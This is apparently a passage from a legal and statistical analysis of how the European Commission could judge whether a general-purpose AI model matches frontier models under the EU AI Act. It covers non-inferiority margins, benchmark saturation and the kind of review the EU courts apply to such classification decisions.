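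When a benchmark is saturated, the leaders all score about the same, so the spread is close to zero and almost any shortfall fails. EFSA has the same problem, and does not apply its equivalence test to a characteristic when it finds no variation among the reference varieties. Measurement error widens the spread and makes the test easier to pass, because luck alone makes equally good models score differently. On a test of 198 questions, a standard deviation of two points among the leaders could be entirely noise.

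Drug trials suggest another method. When researchers test a new drug against an existing one instead of a placebo, regulators expect the margin to be no wider than part of the existing drug's proven advantage over a placebo, often half. For AI, a model that is plainly no longer at the frontier could play the part of the placebo. If the regulator took GPT-5 for this role and GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference, the scores quoted earlier would give these margins:

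| Benchmark | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Half the lead (points) | Lowest matching score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.0 | 96.2 | 13.6 | 82.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 89.1 | 1.3 | 87.8 |

Under a fixed margin of five points, GPT-5 would have counted as matching GPT-5.6 Sol on MMLU-Pro. This method rules that out, and it requires the assessor to check that the test separates strong models from weaker ones. Someone still has to choose the weaker model, but that is easier than finding the exact border of the class, because any clearly outdated model will do. It seems the best available method, and the spread among the leaders can be used to check whether the result is realistic.

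Whichever method the regulator uses, it should also report the verdict for narrower and wider margins. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared eight top-scoring models using a main margin of five points, and also checked margins of three and seven. A small change in the margin can reverse many verdicts. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared variants of one model design by their prediction error, and found five of ten pairs equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all ten at 0.03.

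### Comparisons already made between AI models

The closest precedent in the EU's texts is the "similarly safe or safer" test, which lets providers skip some of the Code of Practice's duties. The European Commission's text requires the new model's benchmark scores to be "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. This is a non-inferiority test with the direction reversed, because a high score on a hazard test counts against the model.

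The phrase in brackets could mean that a higher score is acceptable if the difference is within the measurement error, which would favour small tests, or that the measurement error itself must be negligible, which would require large ones. The rest of the appendix supports the stricter reading, because signatories must allow for uncertainty by adding "a sufficiently wide safety margin". If the reference scores 40% on 500 cyber tasks and the new model scores 41% on another 500, the difference is well within the error, but the new model could be about six points more capable. On the stricter reading, the provider would have to show that a six-point increase does not materially raise the risk.

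The Code therefore counts uncertainty against the party that wants relief. This supports holding uncertainty against a provider that tries to rebut the compute presumption, but it does not support treating uncertainty as proof of parity when the Commission wants to designate a model that is not presumed to be in the class.

The Code also mostly prevents the drift seen with hip implants. A reference model must normally have been through the full risk assessment. "Similarly safe" models skip part of it, so a provider cannot build a chain in which each one serves as the reference for the next. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment. But any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment, provided the signatory knows it well enough and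 has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. US law similarly let makers compare new medical devices with those sold before 1976.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, considers when a modified model becomes a new one. It proposes measuring the distance between the two models' capability profiles, either by adding up the differences across abilities or by taking the largest one. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction then add up. In the invented scores at the start, the candidate led by eight points in mathematics and trailed by one, nine and 25 points elsewhere, so the sum is 43 and the largest difference is 25. For parity, the lead in mathematics should not count as distance, which leaves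 a sum of 35.

Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to set the threshold for how much change makes a model new, because they see no technical answer. Parity raises the same problem, since statistics can show whether a shortfall is smaller than five points but not whether five points is the right margin.

They also consider comparing models answer by answer, but prefer capability profiles for broad changes. Judging parity also requires profiles, because equally capable models can get different questions right. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had identical scores, and in 128 of them the two models succeeded on different questions.

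Other researchers test whether two sets of outputs come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests the assumption that they do by looking for evidence against it. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced outputs that differed from those of the published weights. In simulations, the method could almost always tell two different models apart. It would therefore find a difference between any two companies' leading models, even if they were equally capable, so it cannot show whether one matches the other. The AI Office could use it to check that customers get the same version a provider submits for testing. A related method in *DiFR* (2025) needs about 100 answers per prompt from a reference model that the tester runs locally, along with the model's internal probabilities. Outsiders cannot get those from most leading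 models.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that assumes any change in a model's behaviour is within a tolerance, and raises an alarm only on strong evidence that the change is larger. The starting assumption of a parity test is a legal decision, because it should depend on who has the burden of proof. Assuming that any shortfall is within the margin would suit a provider's attempt to rebut the presumption, because the provider would have to prove that the shortfall is larger. For a designation, the test should assume a shortfall beyond the margin and leave the Commission to disprove it.

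Their method also lets the tester check the results as they arrive. It works like a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against the starting assumption after each batch of prompts. If the assumption is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20, so the tester can stop and reject the assumption as soon as the total reaches €20. An ordinary test loses its 5% guarantee if the tester keeps checking and stops when the result looks favourable. Richter and colleagues measure changes in behaviour such as toxicity, in either direction, so the Commission would need a one-sided version for capability. It could then begin with 500 questions and add more only while the result remained unclear.

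### The cost of each mistake

A false finding of parity puts a less advanced model in the systemic-risk class. Its provider has to pay to meet the extra duties, and the AI Office spends time on a model that probably adds little risk. The burden is heaviest for smaller companies and could discourage them from competing with the leaders.

If the Commission fails to recognise that a model matches the most capable ones, the model can reach the market without the Act's systemic-risk duties. The Commission can often correct this later by designating the model, though that may come too late if users have already downloaded its weights.

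How certain the Commission should be before it acts depends on how bad each error is. If a missed match is as bad as a false finding, it should act when parity is more likely than not. If a missed match is four times as bad, it should act once the probability reaches 20%. Waiting for 95% makes sense only if a false finding is 19 times as bad as a missed match, which is hard to believe for a model with strong cyber capabilities and downloadable weights. A provider could fairly reply that a public authority should not impose duties on a company on the basis of a 20% chance that its model is advanced.

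A wider margin is a poor way to express this caution because it also admits models that everyone agrees are weaker, including ones whose scores are known precisely. The margin should reflect how large a shortfall matters, and the required certainty should reflect the consequences of being wrong. In the worked example, a Commission worried about missing a dangerous model could keep the margin at five points and accept the 88% probability of parity as sufficient.

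## How the EU courts would review a finding of parity

A provider that thinks the Commission set the margin too wide, or made another mistake in the comparison, can ask the EU courts to annul the decision. As of the end of November 2026, nobody appears to have brought a case about classification under the AI Act, and there is no publicly known designation or rejected rebuttal to challenge. The best guides are therefore older rulings on technical decisions by the EU institutions and recent ones on the classification of large online platforms.

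### The action for annulment

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets companies challenge acts of the EU institutions. The company sues in the General Court, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. The judges can annul a decision if the Commission had no power to take it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. They cannot replace it with their own, so the Commission must decide again in line with the judgment. Fines are an exception, because Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Court cancel, reduce or increase them.

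Only acts with binding legal effects are open to challenge. In a dispute about parity, these would be:

- a decision rejecting the provider's arguments against the compute presumption;
- a designation;
- a refusal to lift a designation after a reassessment;
- a delegated act that changes the thresholds, if it affects the provider directly and needs no further decision.

Companies cannot challenge the Commission's Guidelines or draft decisions in the EU courts. A company whose model reaches the frontier with less than 10^25 operations also has nothing to challenge until the Commission takes a decision about it, even though, on the Commission's reading, its duties have already begun.

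The provider has two months from the day it receives the decision to challenge it in court, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. If the decision arrives on 1 March, the deadline is 11 May. A provider that misses the deadline cannot normally dispute the classification later, for instance when the Commission fines it for neglecting its duties.

A company that wants a *rival's* model in the class has to show that the Commission's decision concerns it directly and individually. Opera, which makes a web browser, sued over the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge under the Digital Markets Act. The General Court gave judgment on 2 September 2026, and InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026) lists individual concern and admissibility among its keywords. An AI developer would probably struggle to show individual concern,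 because leaving a rival's model out of the class affects every other developer in much the same way.

Challenging the decision in court does not suspend it. When the EU General Court (2024) refused to suspend TikTok's designation under the Digital Markets Act, it explained that this is because EU acts are presumed lawful. To win a suspension, a provider would have to show urgent, serious and irreparable harm, and compliance costs rarely count because money can be repaid. Judgments are also slow. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, got a ruling in eight months through an expedited procedure, while Meta waited 33 months from its designation to its judgment. Since models now saturate hard benchmarks within a year or two, the judges could be examining a comparison between two models that few people still use, and the provider would have carried out the duties for most of its model's commercial life.

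### What the judges check

How closely the judges look depends on the kind of question:

| Question in a parity dispute | Kind of question | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Is a lead in one domain enough? Does a refusal count as a lack of capability? | Law | The court gives its own answer |
| Did the reference model score 80%? Did a token limit cut off answers? | Fact | The court checks the evidence |
| Which benchmarks, which weights, how wide a margin? | Technical judgement | The court looks for a manifest error |

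The EU courts would decide for themselves what "match or exceed" means, but they would defer to the Commission's choice between two reasonable benchmarks. A manifest error in that choice must be serious enough to make the assessment implausible, so a judge's preference for another method would not be enough.

This limited review still has teeth, as the Commission found in *Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P). In 2001 it had blocked Tetra Laval, a maker of carton packaging, from buying Sidel, which made machines for plastic bottles. It predicted that Tetra would use its strength in cartons to dominate the market for those machines. The General Court annulled the decision, and in 2005 the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal. The judges, it held, must check several things even in complex economic cases, and the General Court applied the same approach to technical questions in *Microsoft*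 (T-201/04) two years later. Applied to benchmark scores, the checks would be:

- *Accurate*: the score belongs to the right version of the model, at the stated setting and in the stated harness.
- *Reliable*: another tester who repeats the test gets about the same result.
- *Consistent*: the two models' scores come from comparable conditions, and the decision does not contradict itself.
- *Complete*: the file includes the unfavourable results, the known faults of the benchmarks and the size of the errors.
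- *Capable of supporting the conclusion*: the scores, if correct, would show parity.

*Tetra Laval* also demanded particularly good evidence for predictions. This would matter if the Commission relied on forecast scores for an unfinished model.

*Technische Universität München* (C-269/90) is even closer to a dispute about parity, because it was about whether one scientific instrument was equivalent to another. The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if nobody in the Community made an equivalent instrument. The Commission consulted a group of experts, decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent and refused the exemption. In 1991 the Court of Justice declared the decision invalid. It held that procedural guarantees matter all the more when judges leave technical assessment to an institution, and that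 the Commission had breached three of them: it had not examined the case carefully and impartially, heard the university or given adequate reasons. Nothing showed that its experts knew enough about chemistry, biology and geography, the fields in which the university would use the microscope. A provider could make the same objection if computer scientists alone decided that its model matched the leading models in biology.

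In *Pfizer* (T-13/99), decided in 2002, the court upheld the Council's ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although its scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk. The court held that an institution may act before the science is settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and only after as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. If it departs from its advisers' opinion, it must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The Commission would have to give such reasons if it designated a model against the advice of the scientific panel. *Pfizer* also supports acting on less than 95% certainty when a model may be dangerous. But the Commission would still have to measure the model to establish that it matches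 the leaders, however serious the risk.

In *CK Telecoms* (C-376/20 P), a 2023 ruling on a merger of mobile networks, the Court of Justice held that the Commission must show that a deal is more likely than not to harm competition. By that standard, the 88% probability of parity in the earlier 500-question example would be enough for a designation. The analogy is imperfect but reasonable, since designation only imposes duties on a company, while a merger ban stops the deal altogether.

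### ByteDance and the word "manifestly"

The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers" and presumes that any company above certain thresholds is one. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the Union, against a threshold of 45 million. ByteDance argued that the presumption should not apply, because its market value came mainly from China, its turnover in the Union was below €7.5 billion, and many TikTok users also used other networks. The Commission rejected these arguments without opening a market investigation.

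The General Court dismissed ByteDance's action (T-1077/23) on 17 July 2024. Four points in the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024) would matter to an AI provider:

- *Proof*: the company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. Doubts or prima facie evidence are not enough.
- *Kinds of evidence*: the Commission cannot refuse an argument merely because the company has not expressed it in figures.
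- *Harmless errors*: the Commission was wrong to treat turnover in the Union as irrelevant, but the court did not annul the decision, because the error could not have changed the outcome.
- *Timing*: a company cannot offer rebuttal evidence to the court that it did not give the Commission.

A provider cannot challenge the Commission's decision with better tests it runs afterwards, so it should include its transcripts, error estimates and comparisons with rival models in its notification.

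ByteDance appealed (C-627/24 P), and on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed that the Court dismiss the appeal. According to *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026), Biondi would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He also thinks the Commission must open an investigation if a company meets that standard, although the law's wording is only "may". His opinion does not bind the judges, but they follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

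The Commission's Guidelines on the AI Act also use the word "manifestly", which does not appear in Article 52 of the Act. Under the Digital Markets Act, this standard decides whether the Commission has to investigate further. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports that every company whose service went to a market investigation avoided designation for that service. The AI Act has no investigation stage, so the standard decides the whole dispute. A provider could argue that a test designed to filter out weak arguments is too strict for a final decision, and that guidelines cannot add a requirement to the Act.

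The argument could backfire, because Article 52 requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks. That is harder than calling a presumption into question, so the Guidelines may be easier to satisfy than the Act. A provider is probably better off holding the Commission to the Guidelines. The Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P) that an institution publishing such rules cannot depart from them if doing so would breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations.

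No court has put a number on "a high degree of plausibility". Suppose the reference model scores 80% and the candidate 72%, each on 500 separate questions, and parity allows a shortfall of up to five points. The probability that the true shortfall exceeds five points is then about 87%. That is below the 95% conventionally used in science, but a provider could fairly call it highly plausible. If the candidate scored 75%, the probability would be about 50%, which would only raise doubt about parity.

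### Meta, Zalando and Amazon

Meta partly won its case against the Commission (T-1078/23) in June 2026. According to the press release *Digital Markets Act* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the General Court upheld the designation of Messenger but annulled that of Marketplace, a classified advertisements service. PwC's *Digital Markets Act* gives two grounds for the annulment. The Commission had relied only on data from the three years before designation and ignored changes made at the end of July 2023, about five weeks before the decision. It had also explained its classification so poorly that neither Meta nor the judges could follow it. The Commission could easily make both mistakes with AI models, because their rankings change within months and their scores mean little without a description of the test.

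The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, offers a simpler comparison because it treats a platform as "very large" once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union. The online shop Zalando disputed its count (T-348/23). Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts other sellers, and only the hosted part is an online platform under the Act. Zalando could not separate the users who had seen other sellers' offers from those who had not, so the Commission was entitled to count them all, according to Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*. The General Court dismissed the action in September 2025, and Zalando said it would appeal. The same reasoning would count against an AI provider that attributes a low score to its model's real limits but cannot separate wrong answers from refusals or truncated ones.

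Amazon had reported more than 45 million users, so it did not contest its numbers and instead argued that the threshold in the legislation breached its fundamental rights (T-367/23). The General Court rejected objections to the admissibility of this challenge but dismissed the action in November 2025 (Global Freedom of Expression, 2026). Amazon has appealed, according to MLex (*Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*). An AI provider could challenge the 10^25 threshold in the same way when it contests a decision about its own model. It would probably lose, because judges give the legislature wide discretion and the compute presumption, unlike the 45 million threshold, can be rebutted.

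### Five likely complaints

The outcome of most complaints would depend on whether the provider is challenging a designation or the rejection of its rebuttal. In a designation, the Commission's own comparison has to support the finding of parity. The provider has to make the case in a rebuttal, so a gap in the Commission's analysis matters only if the provider's evidence was strong enough to need a better answer.

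| Complaint | Against a designation | Against a rejected rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| No published method | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| Saturated benchmark | Probably succeeds if the finding depends on it | Succeeds only if the provider had submitted a better test |
| Unequal elicitation | Probably succeeds if fair testing reverses the result | Succeeds if the provider had raised it and it was decisive |
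| No error analysis | Probably succeeds if the result is close | Probably fails |
| Margin chosen after the scores were seen | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A provider assessed by an unpublished method would have a complaint close to Zalando's. According to heise online's *Classification as VLOP*, Zalando said that the lack of a common way to count users led to inconsistent application of the law. The General Court rejected its argument about legal certainty. In the Meta case, the court also accepted the Commission's counting method for Messenger, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*. A provider would rightly reply that user counts are far easier to predict than capability scores, but the AI Act itself leaves the choice of method to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", and a hearing before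 designation gives the provider a chance to contest them. The complaint would be much stronger against a fine for past conduct, because a company has to be able to foresee what the law will punish.

A *saturated benchmark* produces accurate scores that cannot support the conclusion. GPT-5 trailed the much later GPT-5.6 Sol by less than three points on MMLU-Pro but by 27 on SWE-bench Verified. If the Commission designated a model like GPT-5 because it was within five points of the leader on MMLU-Pro, the provider would only need to point to the SWE-bench Verified gap. Vals AI has publicly retired MMLU-Pro as saturated, so the Commission could hardly claim to have examined the question carefully. The designation would be safe if other, unsaturated tests supported the same finding. In a rebuttal, the provider would have to submit the 27-point gap with its notification. If the Commission then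 dismissed it by citing MMLU-Pro alone, the court would probably annul the decision.

*Unequal elicitation* would be the strongest complaint when it changes the outcome, because judges can understand it without choosing between statistical methods. In the earlier table of harnesses, the candidate was nine points ahead if the Commission compared the candidate's best score with the reference's generic one, and four points behind if it compared both models' best scores. Leaving measurement error aside, a margin of five points means the candidate matches the reference under either comparison, so the error is harmless and the designation stands. With a margin of three points, the fair comparison would reverse the finding of parity.

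The provider also has a right to respond to the evidence against it, but the Commission might give it only a summary of the confidential reports on how the reference model's developer elicited the scores. The ByteDance ruling suggests that the court would annul the finding for withheld details only if the finding depended on them. In that case, the Commission had not told ByteDance that it considered the company to have an "ecosystem" of connected services, but the other grounds were enough to support the decision. The Commission can avoid the issue by using scores that the provider can reproduce as an ordinary customer of the reference model's developer.

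The complaint about *missing error analysis* would depend on how close the scores were. Suppose that in the earlier 500-question example the Commission writes only that 78% is within five points of 80%. The true gap could plausibly be six points, so the judges would need the error analysis to know whether the scores support the decision. The Commission could calculate afterwards that parity was 88% likely, but the courts generally do not let an institution give its reasons for the first time at trial. With 2,000 questions the same scores would show parity even after allowing for error, so the omission would probably be harmless. A provider that contests the presumption with these scores would lose with either number of questions.

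No rule in the AI Act forbids the Commission from choosing a margin after seeing the scores, though doing so looks suspicious. Suppose the candidate is seven points behind the leader and the Commission chooses a margin of eight. To prove misuse of powers, the provider would need objective evidence that the Commission chose eight in order to include its model, and such evidence is rare. The provider would have a better argument from public procurement law. In *TNS Dimarso* (C-6/15), the Court of Justice held that an authority cannot, in principle, fix its method of evaluating tenders after opening them, because of the risk of favouritism. The provider would ask the judges to extend that principle to classification, but they might refuse because no companies are competing for a contract. They would be more receptive if the Commission gave no reason for eight, or if it had used five points in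 an earlier case, which would raise a question of equal treatment. A margin set at half the leader's advantage over an outdated model would be much easier to defend, even if the Commission calculated it after seeing the scores.

### Whether the method needs a delegated act

A provider making any of the five complaints accepts that the Commission may decide how to measure parity. A provider could also object that the Commission set the method in the wrong kind of legal act, as Meta and TikTok did when they challenged their supervisory fees under the Digital Services Act (T-55/24 and T-58/24). Very large platforms pay a fee that depends on their number of users. The Commission had developed a common method for estimating those numbers from third-party data and attached it to each company's fee decision.

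The General Court annulled the decisions in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, it held that the method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee and that the Commission should have put it in a delegated act. The form mattered because the European Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act but not an individual decision. The European Audiovisual Observatory points out that the court did not object to a common method as such. The Commission said it would adopt the delegated act, according to The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025).

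The objection also applies to the method in the JRC proposal. If the Commission published guidelines with the four benchmarks, their weights and the threshold of 0.99, and then classified every model by that formula, the formula would determine which models are in the class, just as the counting method determined who paid what. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the instrument for supplementing benchmarks and indicators is also the delegated act. If the Commission used guidelines instead, the Parliament and the Council would lose their three months to object.

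The Commission's best answer is in the wording of the two laws. The Digital Services Act requires a delegated act for the detailed method of setting fees, but only allows one for the method of counting users, which is used to decide whether a platform is very large. The General Court upheld Zalando's designation although the Commission had not adopted a delegated act on counting users. Article 51(3) of the AI Act falls between these provisions because it requires delegated acts, but only "when necessary". The Commission could add that Article 51(1)(a) already requires it to use indicators and benchmarks, so it can apply the definition without waiting for a further act. Its guidelines would not bind any provider or court, and each decision would still rest on the evidence about one model.

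This answer is convincing for guidelines that explain which evidence the Commission finds useful, but weak for a formula that settles every case. The difference is whether a provider can still win with evidence from outside the formula. If a model scores 1.04 but its provider shows that it fails at every long task on a computer, the Commission must be willing to consider that evidence. If its officials always reply that 1.04 is above 0.99, the judges would probably treat the guidelines as a binding rule in the wrong form. Putting the domains and selection criteria in a delegated act and the current tests in guidelines, as suggested earlier, would remove most of this risk.

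Annulment would also have different consequences than it did in the fee cases. In those cases, the court kept the annulled decisions in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, because it found nothing wrong with the duty to pay. An unlawful method for judging parity would put in doubt whether the provider belongs in the class, so the court would have less reason to preserve a designation that relied on it. The Commission might still persuade the court to preserve the designation temporarily if the model had serious cyber capabilities. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations would gain much less from winning, because the compute presumption would still apply and its duties would continue while the Commission reconsidered the provider's arguments.
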